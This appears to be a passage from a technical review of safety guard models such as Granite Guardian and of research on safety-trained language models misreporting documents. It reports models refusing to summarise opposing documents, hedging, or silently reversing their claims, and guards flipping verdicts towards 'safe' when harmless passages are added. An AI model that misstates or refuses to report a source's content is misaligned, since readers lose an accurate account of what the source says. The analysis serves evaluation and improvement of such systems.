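### From a criterion to a verdict

The prompt for version 3.0 first tells the model that it is a safety agent and which message to judge. It then gives the text and the definition of a single risk, and asks whether the message is harmful under that definition. The model must answer "Yes" or "No". For a support check, the text consists of the document and the response. For a harm check on a response, it contains only the user's message and the response.

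"Yes" therefore means that the claim is *unsupported*, whereas the *MiniCheck* models return 1 for a supported claim. Anyone who replaces one with the other has to reverse the verdicts.

Version 4.1, from April 2026, checks whether the last response meets a stated criterion, instead of whether a message is harmful, as before. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* explains that the user adds a block of text at the end of the conversation, which tells the model whether to reason first, states the criterion, and asks for "yes" if the response meets it and "no" otherwise. The criterion can be built in or any rule the user writes. The built-in criterion for support describes a fault, so "yes" still means unsupported. It covers invented details, misreadings of the document and conclusions that go beyond it.

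IBM's documentation illustrates the support check with an example about Andy Warhol's 1964 film *Eat*. According to the source document, Jonas Mekas, who was born on December 24, 1922, first showed the film on July 16, 1964, at the Washington Square Gallery. The response to be checked gives the right presenter and gallery but uses Mekas's birth date as the date of the screening.

All the details in the response appear somewhere in the document, so a checker that relied on shared wording could easily accept it. With reasoning turned on, version 3.3 picks out the relevant sentences, compares the dates and identifies the one in the response as Mekas's date of birth. It then marks "on December 24, 1922" as the error and outputs "yes".

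The example illustrates the method well but is an easy test. The document contradicts the response outright, and nobody could have shown a 1964 film in 1922. A response stating that admission to the screening was free would be harder to reject, because it is plausible and the document doesn't mention admission.

### From a token to a score

Padhi and colleagues turned the yes-or-no answer into a score using the token probabilities described earlier, but counted different spellings of each answer. They took the 20 most probable first tokens, added up the probabilities of those containing "yes" in any capitalisation, and did the same for "no". The probability that the risk is present is the "yes" sum divided by the total of the two sums.

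Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, "yes" 12%, "No" 44% and "no" 2%. The sums are 52% and 46%, so the probability of risk is 52/98, or about 53%. But the model's printed answer depends only on the most probable token, which is "No". A user who relies on the printed answer would therefore accept a claim that a 50% risk threshold would reject. Such conflicts can arise only in close cases and are probably rare, since the training examples all use the same spelling.

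### Version 3.0 against specialised checkers

Padhi and colleagues used nine datasets from *TRUE* to test how well models judge whether a source supports a claim. They compared Granite Guardian with three specialised checkers: MiniCheck 7B, WeCheck and ANLI-T5. WeCheck has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained partly on labels from automatic metrics. ANLI-T5 has 11 billion parameters and was trained on the ANLI entailment dataset. The scores below are AUCs, where random guessing would score 0.5.

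| Model | MNBM | QAGS-XSum | DialFact | Q² | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.719 | 0.836 | 0.946 | 0.913 | 0.854 |
| WeCheck | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| ANLI-T5 | 0.779 | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.712 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.800 |

The 8B version came second on average, although, unlike the other three, it had also learned to judge harm. It was the best of the five on DialFact and Q², which contain statements from conversations. It was the second worst on MNBM, which contains the one-sentence news summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected.

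The training data may explain this pattern. Granite Guardian was trained on answers to questions, which resemble statements in a conversation. The synthetic errors in its training data mostly distorted existing details, whereas one-sentence news summaries often add details that the article lacks. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good verdicts. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025) gives balanced accuracy on the same nine datasets. Version 3.1 scored only 63.0% on DialFact, where version 3.0 had an AUC of 0.946. An AUC that high would normally allow a balanced accuracy in the high 80s with a well-chosen threshold. The default threshold was probably wrong for this dataset, unless version 3.1 was much worse than version 3.0 or IBM tested it on different claims. Version 3.3 did somewhat better, with 68.4% without reasoning and 72.2% with it.

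### Later versions on LLM-AggreFact

IBM tested the later versions on LLM-AggreFact, which makes them easier to compare with other checkers. The next table gives their average balanced accuracy on the benchmark's eleven datasets. The last column gives F1 scores, without reasoning, for detecting harm on a separate group of datasets.

| Version | Support, without reasoning | Support, with reasoning | Harm |
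|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B | 70.9 | – | 79 |
| 3.2 5B | 66.5 | – | 78 |
| 3.3 8B (August 2025) | 76.1 | 76.5 | 81 |
| 4.1 8B (April 2026) | 76.0 | 76.4 | 79 |

The table that Bergeron and colleagues took from the public leaderboard also gives version 3.3 a score of 76.5. This matches Mistral Large 2, a general model with 123 billion parameters. MiniCheck 7B scores slightly higher (77.4) and GPT-4o slightly lower (75.9), but these gaps are too small to rank the models.

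IBM reported in October 2025 that Granite Guardian had always been among the leaderboard's top three. Version 4.1 would rank below the top six on the November 2026 leaderboard, though its gap to sixth place could be due to chance.

Most of the progress came between versions 3.1 and 3.3. Without reasoning, the score rose from 57.0 to 73.8 on AggreFact-XSum and from 53.2 to 66.9 on AggreFact-CNN. These two sets of news summaries account for more than half of the average gain. Version 3.1 did little better than guessing on them, which is consistent with version 3.0's low score on MNBM. The improvement could have come from better training examples, a better base model or both, and IBM's model card doesn't specify which.

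Version 4.1 has almost the same average as version 3.3. With reasoning, it lost 5.5 points on AggreFact-CNN, but that dataset has too few unsupported summaries for the drop to mean much. On the other ten datasets it averaged 78.0, compared with 77.6 for version 3.3.

Reasoning before the verdict added only 0.4 points in each version and slightly lowered both versions' harm scores. Its effect on individual datasets was inconsistent. On WiCE, for instance, it raised version 3.3's score by 5.3 points and lowered version 4.1's by 1.6. The main benefit of reasoning is therefore the written explanation, though IBM Research warns that this may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

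### A sharp improvement on custom criteria

Version 4.1 mainly improves at judging text against rules that users write. IBM tested this on IFEval, where a rule might require the whole response to be in quotation marks, and on InfoBench, which breaks an instruction into yes-or-no questions about the response. The figures show balanced accuracy without reasoning, and the InfoBench scores use labels from human annotators.

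| Model | IFEval | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, with no guard training | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 84.4 | 70.6 |

Version 3.3 already accepted custom criteria but scored about the same as guessing. With reasoning it scored even lower, 36.6 on InfoBench. Reversing all its verdicts would have raised this to 63.4, so it may have mixed up the two answers. It had learned from built-in criteria in which "yes" meant that something was wrong with the text, but in a test of whether a response follows an instruction, "yes" presumably meant that nothing was wrong. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read could also have lowered the score.

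A guard can thus accept a new criterion without being able to apply it well. The same could happen if someone gave a definition of an unsupported claim to ShieldGemma or Llama Guard, which, unlike version 3.3, were not trained on support examples.

### What could explain the accuracy

The published results don't show how much of Granite Guardian's accuracy on support comes from the harm labels, the support examples or the underlying Granite model. To separate these, IBM would have to train the same base model several times, leaving out one part of the data each time, and test every version on the same claims. Neither the 2024 paper nor the model cards for versions 3.3 and 4.1 report such an experiment. They also don't give LLM-AggreFact scores for Granite models without guard training, which IBM compares with Granite Guardian only on custom criteria.

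Padhi and colleagues suggest that safety training helps. They got better results starting from the instruction-tuned Granite model than from the plain one, which had only learned to predict text. They hypothesise that earlier safety training had taught the instruction-tuned model to distinguish desirable from undesirable content, which made it easier to turn into a guard.

But instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow directions and use a chat format. Granite Guardian's prompt contains detailed directions, and the researchers deliberately kept the instruction-tuned model's chat format, so these skills alone could explain the difference. The researchers also gave no figures for this comparison and did not separate support from harm, so the hypothesis remains untested.

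To make version 3.2 smaller and faster, IBM Research removed about 30% of the guard's parameters and retrained the rest on the same data. *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that this made the model 1.4 times as fast without any loss of accuracy. That is nearly true for harm, where the F1 score fell from 79 to 78. On support, however, version 3.2 scored 4.4 points lower than version 3.1, and on RAGTruth it fell from 76.8 to 63.0.

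If checking support and recognising harm were closely linked skills, they should have declined together. The pruning seems to have damaged an ability that checking support needs and recognising harm mostly doesn't, perhaps the ability to compare details across a long text. This is only one comparison, and version 3.2 also gained features, such as flagging harm in longer conversations, that could have affected its score.

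Comparisons with other model families suggest that the base model matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size as Granite Guardian 3.1, scored 70.3 with a zero-shot prompt. Granite Guardian 3.1 scored 70.9 after its training on harm and support. The untuned Granite model may have been weaker than Llama, in which case the training added more than 0.6 points.

Training on support examples alone can also raise scores by a few points. In the HalluGuard experiment by Bergeron and colleagues, Qwen3-4B went from 73.8 to 75.7 without any examples about harm. If the Granite model behind version 3.3 started at a similar level, its support examples could account for the whole improvement, but confirming this would require a score for that model. The harm labels may still have helped, but the published results can be explained without them.

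### When documents change a safety verdict

A guard needs the document to check whether it supports a claim, but not to check for harm, and including it in a harm check can make the verdict worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with two general models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, prompted with Llama Guard's instructions. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages retrieved for that request. The passages were harmless and did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

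On average, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of the requests. The models also judged more than 54,000 responses to these requests, with and without the passages, and 8.4% of their verdicts changed. Of 150 such changes checked by hand, 64% were from right to wrong.

A single passage had most of the effect, so the length of the added text was not the main cause. When the models judged responses, random passages also changed many verdicts, though somewhat less often than relevant ones for four of the five models.

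The researchers then tested harmless requests that safety systems tend to refuse by mistake, using 1,569 of them. The encyclopedic passages changed about 14% of the guards' verdicts, and this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. Such text therefore seems to push guards towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complex.

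Two simple remedies helped only slightly. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer cut the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for responses. Telling the models to ignore the retrieved passages made their verdicts on responses more stable. For requests, this instruction reduced the changes in three of the five models, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

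These results concern harm, so they don't show that guards are bad at checking whether a document supports a claim. The document is a distraction when a guard is checking for harm, but a support check has to judge the claim against it. The results matter to anyone who wants a single guard to do both checks. It is safer to run them separately and include the document only in the support check.

Granite Guardian's original format already works this way, because each prompt contains one criterion and the harm check leaves out the document. But many applications paste retrieved passages into the user's message, so the harm check would receive them anyway. She and colleagues did not test Granite Guardian, so it is unclear whether its training with documents would make it more stable.

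A bias towards "safe" would be just as undesirable in a support check, because it would make Granite Guardian pass unsupported claims. Readers can't tell from IBM's published balanced accuracy and AUC figures whether this happens.

### Pointing to the evidence

An editor who receives a warning also needs to know which words caused it. Wu and colleagues tested whether guards can identify those words. They generated reasoning and responses for 1,993 prompts, using two general models and versions of those models altered to stop them refusing. Three other language models labelled the results as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that justified each label. The researchers took the majority label and kept only quotations that appeared word for word in the text. People relabelled any item left without a usable quotation.

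Only four of the 18 guards explain their verdicts, so only these four could take the evidence test. Wu and colleagues measured how many words the guard's evidence shared with the reference quotations:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in guard's evidence}+\text{words in reference}}$$

The table compares this with the F1 score of each guard's verdicts on final responses.

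| Guard | Verdict (F1) | Evidence overlap |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.1 | 13.7 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.5 | 13.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | 81.4 | 9.9 |

YuFeng-XGuard 8B also had the best evidence scores for prompts (11.7%) and reasoning (14.9%). Wu and colleagues conclude that guards have difficulty finding the evidence for their own verdicts.

The scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the formula penalises long explanations. Suppose the reference quotation has ten words and a guard writes a 125-word explanation that includes all ten. The overlap is 20/135, or about 15%, which is as high as the best result in the study. If the researchers compared whole explanations with short quotations, a guard could have found all the evidence and still scored badly.

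Another difficulty is that more than half of the final responses were safe, and usually no particular words make a text safe, so two careful readers could quote different passages. Language models also chose most of the reference quotations, and may have chosen poorly. The study therefore shows that these explanations rarely match the reference quotations, but not how often they would mislead a reader.

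Evidence should be easier to define in a support check, at least for some claims. If a document supports or contradicts a claim, the evidence is the sentences that establish the claim or conflict with it. If the document never mentions the claim, there is no passage to quote, but a guard can still mark the unsupported words in the response.

Granite Guardian 3.3 does this in the *Eat* example, where it marks only the incorrect date. However, Wu and colleagues did not include it in their tests of guards, and IBM's model cards report scores only for its yes-or-no verdict, not for how often it marks the right words.

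## How safety training changes a general model's reading of a document

A false document can support a false claim, so a checker sometimes has to mark dangerous advice as supported. If a report says a large study concluded that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs, the correct verdict on that claim is "supported". A general model that has learned to correct harmful advice may instead answer that the report contradicts the claim.

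In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in 22 versions of general models. Nineteen were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse families. The other three were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers queried in May 2026. They call the effect "alignment-induced unfaithfulness", though their experiments suggest that safety training causes only part of it.

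### Documents that differ in one claim

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The *confirming* version makes a claim that the models presumably believe, and the *opposing* version makes one that conflicts with that belief.

| Topics | Pairs | Confirming claim | Opposing claim |
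|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 386 | Infants should sleep on their backs. | Infants should sleep on their stomachs. |
| Factual and mathematical | 248 | The Earth orbits the Sun. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| Contested | 306 | The multiverse is untestable speculation. | The multiverse is a scientific hypothesis supported by cosmology. |

The contested topics are a control, because a model should have no firm belief about them. Of the 386 safety pairs, 282 concern social groups and the rest concern health or scientific misinformation.

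The main measure is the *FaithGap*:

$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{faithful}_{\text{confirming}}-\text{faithful}_{\text{opposing}}$$

Each term is the percentage of documents of that type that the model reports faithfully, so FaithGap is in percentage points. When asked for one-sentence summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99.0% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones, a FaithGap of 32.3 points. Counting by pairs gives the same figure. Of the 940 pairs, Claude was faithful only to the confirming document in 311 and only to the opposing one in 7, and (311 − 7)/940 is 32.3%. If agreement made no difference, the two counts would be about equal.

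Zahraei and colleagues intended the two documents in a pair to differ only in whether the claim is true. On social topics, the documents also differ in offensiveness. For instance, one claim is a racist generalisation and the other states that race does not determine behaviour. The gap on these topics therefore reflects both a model's tendency to reject false claims and its tendency to avoid repeating offensive ones.

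### The gap in entailment verdicts

One version of the test is almost the same as checking a claim. The model gets a document and a claim and has to answer whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The prompt tells the model to use only the document. The claim is always what the document presents as the study's conclusion, so the correct answer is always "support".

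Averaged over the 19 open models, the FaithGap was 33.0 points on safety topics, 13.2 on factual and mathematical topics and 0.8 on contested ones. The models therefore had little trouble with the template, but went wrong when they had reason to reject the claim.

These averages depend heavily on two families, because 13 of the 19 models are successive training stages of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The following table leaves out the intermediate stages and gives the FaithGap over all 940 pairs.

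| Model | Entailment verdicts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.8 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 30.0 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 37.5 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.5 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.7 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 20.5 |
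| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 32.3 |

Six of the ten open models have entailment gaps below 9 points, while Llama 3.1 70B and both Tulu 3 models have gaps of 30 or more. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a forced choice widens the gap because models can no longer hedge. This holds for the average gap on safety topics, but eight of the 13 models in the table have a smaller gap in entailment verdicts than in summaries.

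The researchers also describe a "reverse scaling law", under which larger and more capable models are less faithful. The larger model had the larger entailment gap in four of the five open families, but the difference between the two sizes was 34 points for Llama and only 4 for Aya Expanse. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a law. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama 3.1 70B but had a gap of only 6.6 points.

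Post-training matters at least as much as model size. Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B started from the same base model, but the gap was 2.9 points after Meta's post-training and 30.0 points after the Tulu 3 recipe.

The experiment measures how often a model rejects a supported claim that conflicts with what it learned in training, but not how often it accepts an unsupported claim that agrees with what it learned. A model that answered "support" every time would therefore have a perfect score and a FaithGap of zero. Measuring the second kind of error requires documents with the evidence removed.

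The documents in LLM-AggreFact are mostly ordinary articles, transcripts and search results, so accuracy on it would barely reflect how often either model disagrees with its sources. A general model could rank near the top and still misjudge a false medical report. Zahraei and colleagues tested no specialised checkers or guard models. *MiniCheck*'s training method, which pairs the same claim with documents that do and don't support it, should discourage a model from judging a claim by its plausibility, but nobody seems to have tested this with false documents.

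### What happens to the claim in a summary

The researchers could see from the summaries what models did instead of reporting the claim, and they sorted the outputs into eight types. The invented examples below are for a document that says a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Type | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
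| Separate disclaimer | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | This satirical text imagines a study of the Sun's orbit. | No |
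| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

Silent reversal is the most harmful of these, because readers come away believing that the document says the opposite of what it actually says. After a refusal, readers at least know that something is missing.

All 22 models had a positive FaithGap on summaries, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on factual and mathematical topics and −0.4 on contested topics. Models with similar gaps failed in different ways. On opposing safety documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. A version of Tulu 3 70B never refused but reversed 46.9% of the claims. GPT-4o reversed 14.5% and hedged or added editorial labels in another 21%. Gemma 3 27B often used the separate disclaimer,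 which kept its gap fairly small.

Under the strict rules for hedging, a summary counts as unfaithful if it weakens "confirmed" to "claims" or adds "according to the document". Many editors would consider such attribution good practice, especially for a surprising claim. Counting it as faithful would reduce the gap for models that mostly hedge, but would make little difference for Claude or Tulu 3 70B.

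### Reasoning before the summary

Asking each model to reason step by step before summarising widened the FaithGap for 17 of the 22 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

With reasoning, Claude's FaithGap hardly changed, at 32.1 points, but both faithfulness rates fell sharply. Claude was faithful to only 10.3% of opposing documents and 42.4% of confirming ones. It often described the document as a parody, a fabrication or a thought experiment, even when the claim was true. The FaithGap measures only the difference between the two rates, so it should always be reported with them.

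Another model then classified the reasoning of the three closed or very large models. In 65.1% of its reasoning on opposing documents, Claude described the source as misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy and used this to justify departing from it. On social topics the figure was 96.7%. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style and then change the claim without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81.3% of cases. The models almost never committed to a faithful summary in their reasoning and then wrote an unfaithful one, so they were not hiding a plan to override the document.

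Someone who reads a checker's reasoning to catch mistakes can notice Claude's failure if they remember the task, because the reasoning shows that Claude has started judging whether the source is credible. GPT-4o's reasoning gives no such sign of its failure. The researchers did not test reasoning with the entailment prompt, where it could have a different effect.

### When the gap appears in training

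Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are useful for studying the cause because their developers released versions from several training stages. These stages are, in order, supervised training on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems. The next table gives the FaithGap after each stage.

| Model | Stage | Summaries | Entailment verdicts |
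|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Supervised | 6.3 | 28.2 |
| | DPO | 26.1 | 31.4 |
| | Final | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Supervised | 4.2 | 34.1 |
| | DPO | 31.2 | 37.5 |
| | Final | 31.4 | 37.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Supervised | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| | DPO | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| | Final | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Supervised | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| | DPO | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| | Final | 21.0 | 20.5 |

In summaries, the largest increase came with DPO in every case. DPO also changed how Tulu 3 70B failed. Before DPO, the model summarised 90.9% of opposing safety documents faithfully and silently reversed 6.2%. After DPO, it summarised 36.3% faithfully and silently reversed 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

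The entailment verdicts do not fit this account as well. OLMo 3 32B's gap jumped after DPO, but both Tulu 3 models already had most of theirs after supervised training. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained without safety data at the supervised stage had an entailment gap of 27.6 points, compared with 28.2 points with that data, so safety examples can't explain much of that model's gap. The model may have confused whether the document supports the claim with whether the claim is true, a mistake it would have less chance to make in a summary.

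Two other studies suggest that ordinary instruction tuning can make a model rely less on the text it receives. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes this to training examples that a model can answer from what it already knows, which teach it that the supplied text is often unnecessary. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions in three model families and found that the tuned versions were much less likely to follow a short false statement in the prompt. The paper treats this as good judgement, which it is when the model is answering a question about the world, but the same habit produces a wrong verdict when the task is to check a claim against a supplied text.

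To examine DPO's effect more closely, Zahraei and colleagues had the finished OLMo 3 7B write 128 summaries for each prompt and sorted them into faithful and unfaithful ones. They then scored the same summaries with each earlier version of the model:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt with the document, *y* is the summary, and |*y*| is the summary's length in tokens. A high score means that the summary is much more probable with the document than without it. Every version of the model scored the faithful summary higher more than half the time. On safety topics, this preference fell markedly after DPO and only partly recovered, while on other topics it changed little.

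The researchers propose that preference data cause the drop. If the people or models comparing answers favour the "harmless and helpful" one, they may mark a faithful summary of a harmful document as worse. To test this, the researchers used Tulu 3's reward model, which was trained on preference data to predict which of two answers is better. It rated the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics and 78.6% on safety topics. The preference data therefore seem to favour faithfulness on both kinds of topic, but less strongly on safety topics.

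Simple factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, gave the opposite result. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in only 23.1% of these pairs. Those responses came from fixed templates. When the researchers used real model outputs instead, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful ones on safety topics, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

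### Training without safety data

The most direct evidence about safety training comes from a controlled experiment by Zahraei and colleagues. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with supervised training and DPO on the full Tulu 3 data, then repeated the process without the safety data. To filter the data, they used a language model to check whether the assistant in each training conversation had refused, warned, moralised or softened its answer for safety reasons. They kept only the conversations confidently classified as free of such behaviour, and repeated some of them to restore the original amount of data.

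| Training | Safety score | FaithGap, safety | FaithGap, factual and mathematical | FaithGap, contested | FaithGap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Without safety data, the gap on safety topics was 2.2 points smaller after supervised training and 7.5 points smaller after DPO. On factual and mathematical topics it was slightly larger, by 0.3 and 4.2 points. The overall gap hardly changed, because these effects partly cancel and safety topics make up only 386 of the 940 pairs. After DPO, the overall change was

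$$\frac{386(-7.5)+248(+4.2)+306(+1.1)}{940}\approx-1.6$$

The improvement on safety topics alone would have cut the overall gap by 3.1 points, but the increases on the other two groups offset about half of that.

Safety data seem to play a more modest role in unfaithfulness on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues conclude when they call the data a primary driver. Removing the data narrowed the gap after DPO by 7.5 of 40.4 points, less than a fifth, although it cut the model's safety score by about 40%. The 2.2-point improvement after supervised training could be due to chance with 386 pairs, and so could the increases on factual topics. The 7.5-point improvement is probably real, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so a second run might give a different figure.

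Some of the remaining gap may come from training examples that the filter was designed to keep. Under its instructions, correcting a fact without intending to moderate content did not count as safety behaviour. A model trained on the filtered data could therefore still learn to correct a user who writes that vaccines alter DNA. Helpful correction and safety training both discourage a model from repeating falsehoods, and this experiment removed only the safety training.

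### An instruction to be faithful

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states, without adding its own knowledge, opinion or judgement. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with 15 models. The table shows, for some of these models, the share of opposing documents they summarised faithfully.

| Model | Standard prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
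| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

The median improvement was 8.8 points. Four models got worse and one stayed the same. Gemma 3 12B had often reported claims about social groups accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on these claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An instruction that asks for an accurate report and allows a separate note might have avoided this.

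The remedy is less promising for claim checking. The entailment prompt already included a similar instruction, yet Claude still had a gap of 37.2 points and GPT-4o a gap of 22.5 points. Anyone who uses such a prompt should test it with their chosen model on documents that state falsehoods.

### Rebuilding the preference pairs

The second remedy changes the training. Zahraei and colleagues started from the supervised-trained version of Tulu 3 8B and repeated DPO with 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the better answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the worse one an unfaithful summary. On summaries without a system prompt, the FaithGap was 21.6 points for the original DPO version and 10.7 for the new one.

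Nearly all the gain was on safety topics, where the share of opposing documents summarised faithfully rose from 55.2% to 85.0%. On factual and mathematical topics, the share stayed at about 82%. The choice of preference data can therefore greatly affect how faithfully a model summarises opposing documents on the topics where safety training should matter most.

But the supervised model the researchers started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same conditions. The new DPO stage avoided most of the damage done by the original one, but didn't improve on the supervised model. If the 1,119 pairs were all the preference data it used, some of the benefit may have come from leaving out the original data. The researchers also did not measure whether the new model had become less capable or less safe, so a developer can't tell whether the remedy is worth using.

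*TrueBrief* (2026) supports the idea that the data matter more than the method. It used DPO to make small models' summaries *more* faithful, and its success depended heavily on the quality of the preference pairs. The best results came from pairs that included both material misused from the document and material added from outside it.

Developers can also reward faithfulness directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model writes long answers about supplied documents and a judge checks that the documents support every claim. This could reduce the FaithGap if the training included documents the model would judge false and the judge did not have the same bias. A judge that did would penalise faithful answers about false documents and widen the gap.

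A third approach alters the model while it runs. In Gemma 3 27B, one pattern of internal activity distinguished opposing documents from confirming ones. Removing it made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful in a small, hand-picked set of safety documents, though a second scoring method gave only 4 of 6. In a separate test on 100 documents, pushing the activity in a related direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. One end of the pattern corresponded to words like "according" and the other to words like "although" and "unfortunately", so the pattern may control whether the model reports a source or distances itself from it.

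### From constructed documents to real ones

The documents in these experiments look authoritative, but many of their claims are absurd, such as that an international study has proved a wrong answer to a calculus problem. Real reports rarely contain such claims, and a model could reasonably treat them as mistakes or tricks. The FaithGap is therefore a poor estimate of how often errors occur in normal use.

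To get closer to normal use, Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the summaries counted as unfaithful. Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common failure. Reasoning reduced the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%, whereas it had usually made results worse with the constructed documents.

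The researchers overstate their result when they call these rates a lower bound on how common the problem is, because the experiment had no accurate versions of the posts for comparison. The models might have written "the author claims" just as often about accurate posts, which would be sensible for an anonymous post. The experiment does show that silent reversal is rare with short, informal texts.

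Other research also suggests that the effect depends on the situation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single passage that conflicted with what they had learned. Four followed the passage at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts have little effect on tasks that need almost no knowledge but substantially impair performance on tasks that need a lot. A claim check should need almost none, and the low entailment gaps of models such as Aya Expanse and OLMo 3 7B are consistent with that. The high gaps of other models suggest that they treat the check as a question about the world.

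An automated judge, Qwen2.5 32B, labelled the summaries as faithful or unfaithful. On 100 outputs, its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators every time, but a judge with an error rate of up to 3% could still get a perfect score on so small a sample, and all 100 outputs came from one model. *Task Matters* also warns that the knowledge of models used as judges may bias their verdicts. This is less of a problem for the entailment results, because each answer begins with a letter that needs little interpretation.

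No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Zahraei and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the entailment test and related tests, but excluded both because their outputs were empty or unusable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the newest model with results, and the size of the gap in later models is unknown.

### Reporting a source and advising a reader

A model is sometimes right to depart from the document. If a parent asks how a baby should sleep and the model has found a false report, it should give the correct advice. Zahraei and colleagues criticise departures only when the model was asked to report what a source states. They also count an accurate summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful, so a model can warn the reader without misrepresenting the document.

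In a chat, it is harder to separate what a document says from whether it is reliable, because someone who asks for a summary of a medical report may then act on it. Checking a claim is simpler because the model only has to decide whether the document supports the claim, even if the document is unreliable.

How much the bias matters depends on the documents. An editor who checks summaries against reliable articles will seldom encounter it. It matters more to someone who catalogues misinformation, extracts patients' own accounts from clinical notes or summarises legal testimony, because they may need to record false statements. The bias could also affect accurate reports of findings that overturn what was accepted when a model was trained, because the model would treat such reports as opposing documents.

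### Truthful answers and weaker refusals

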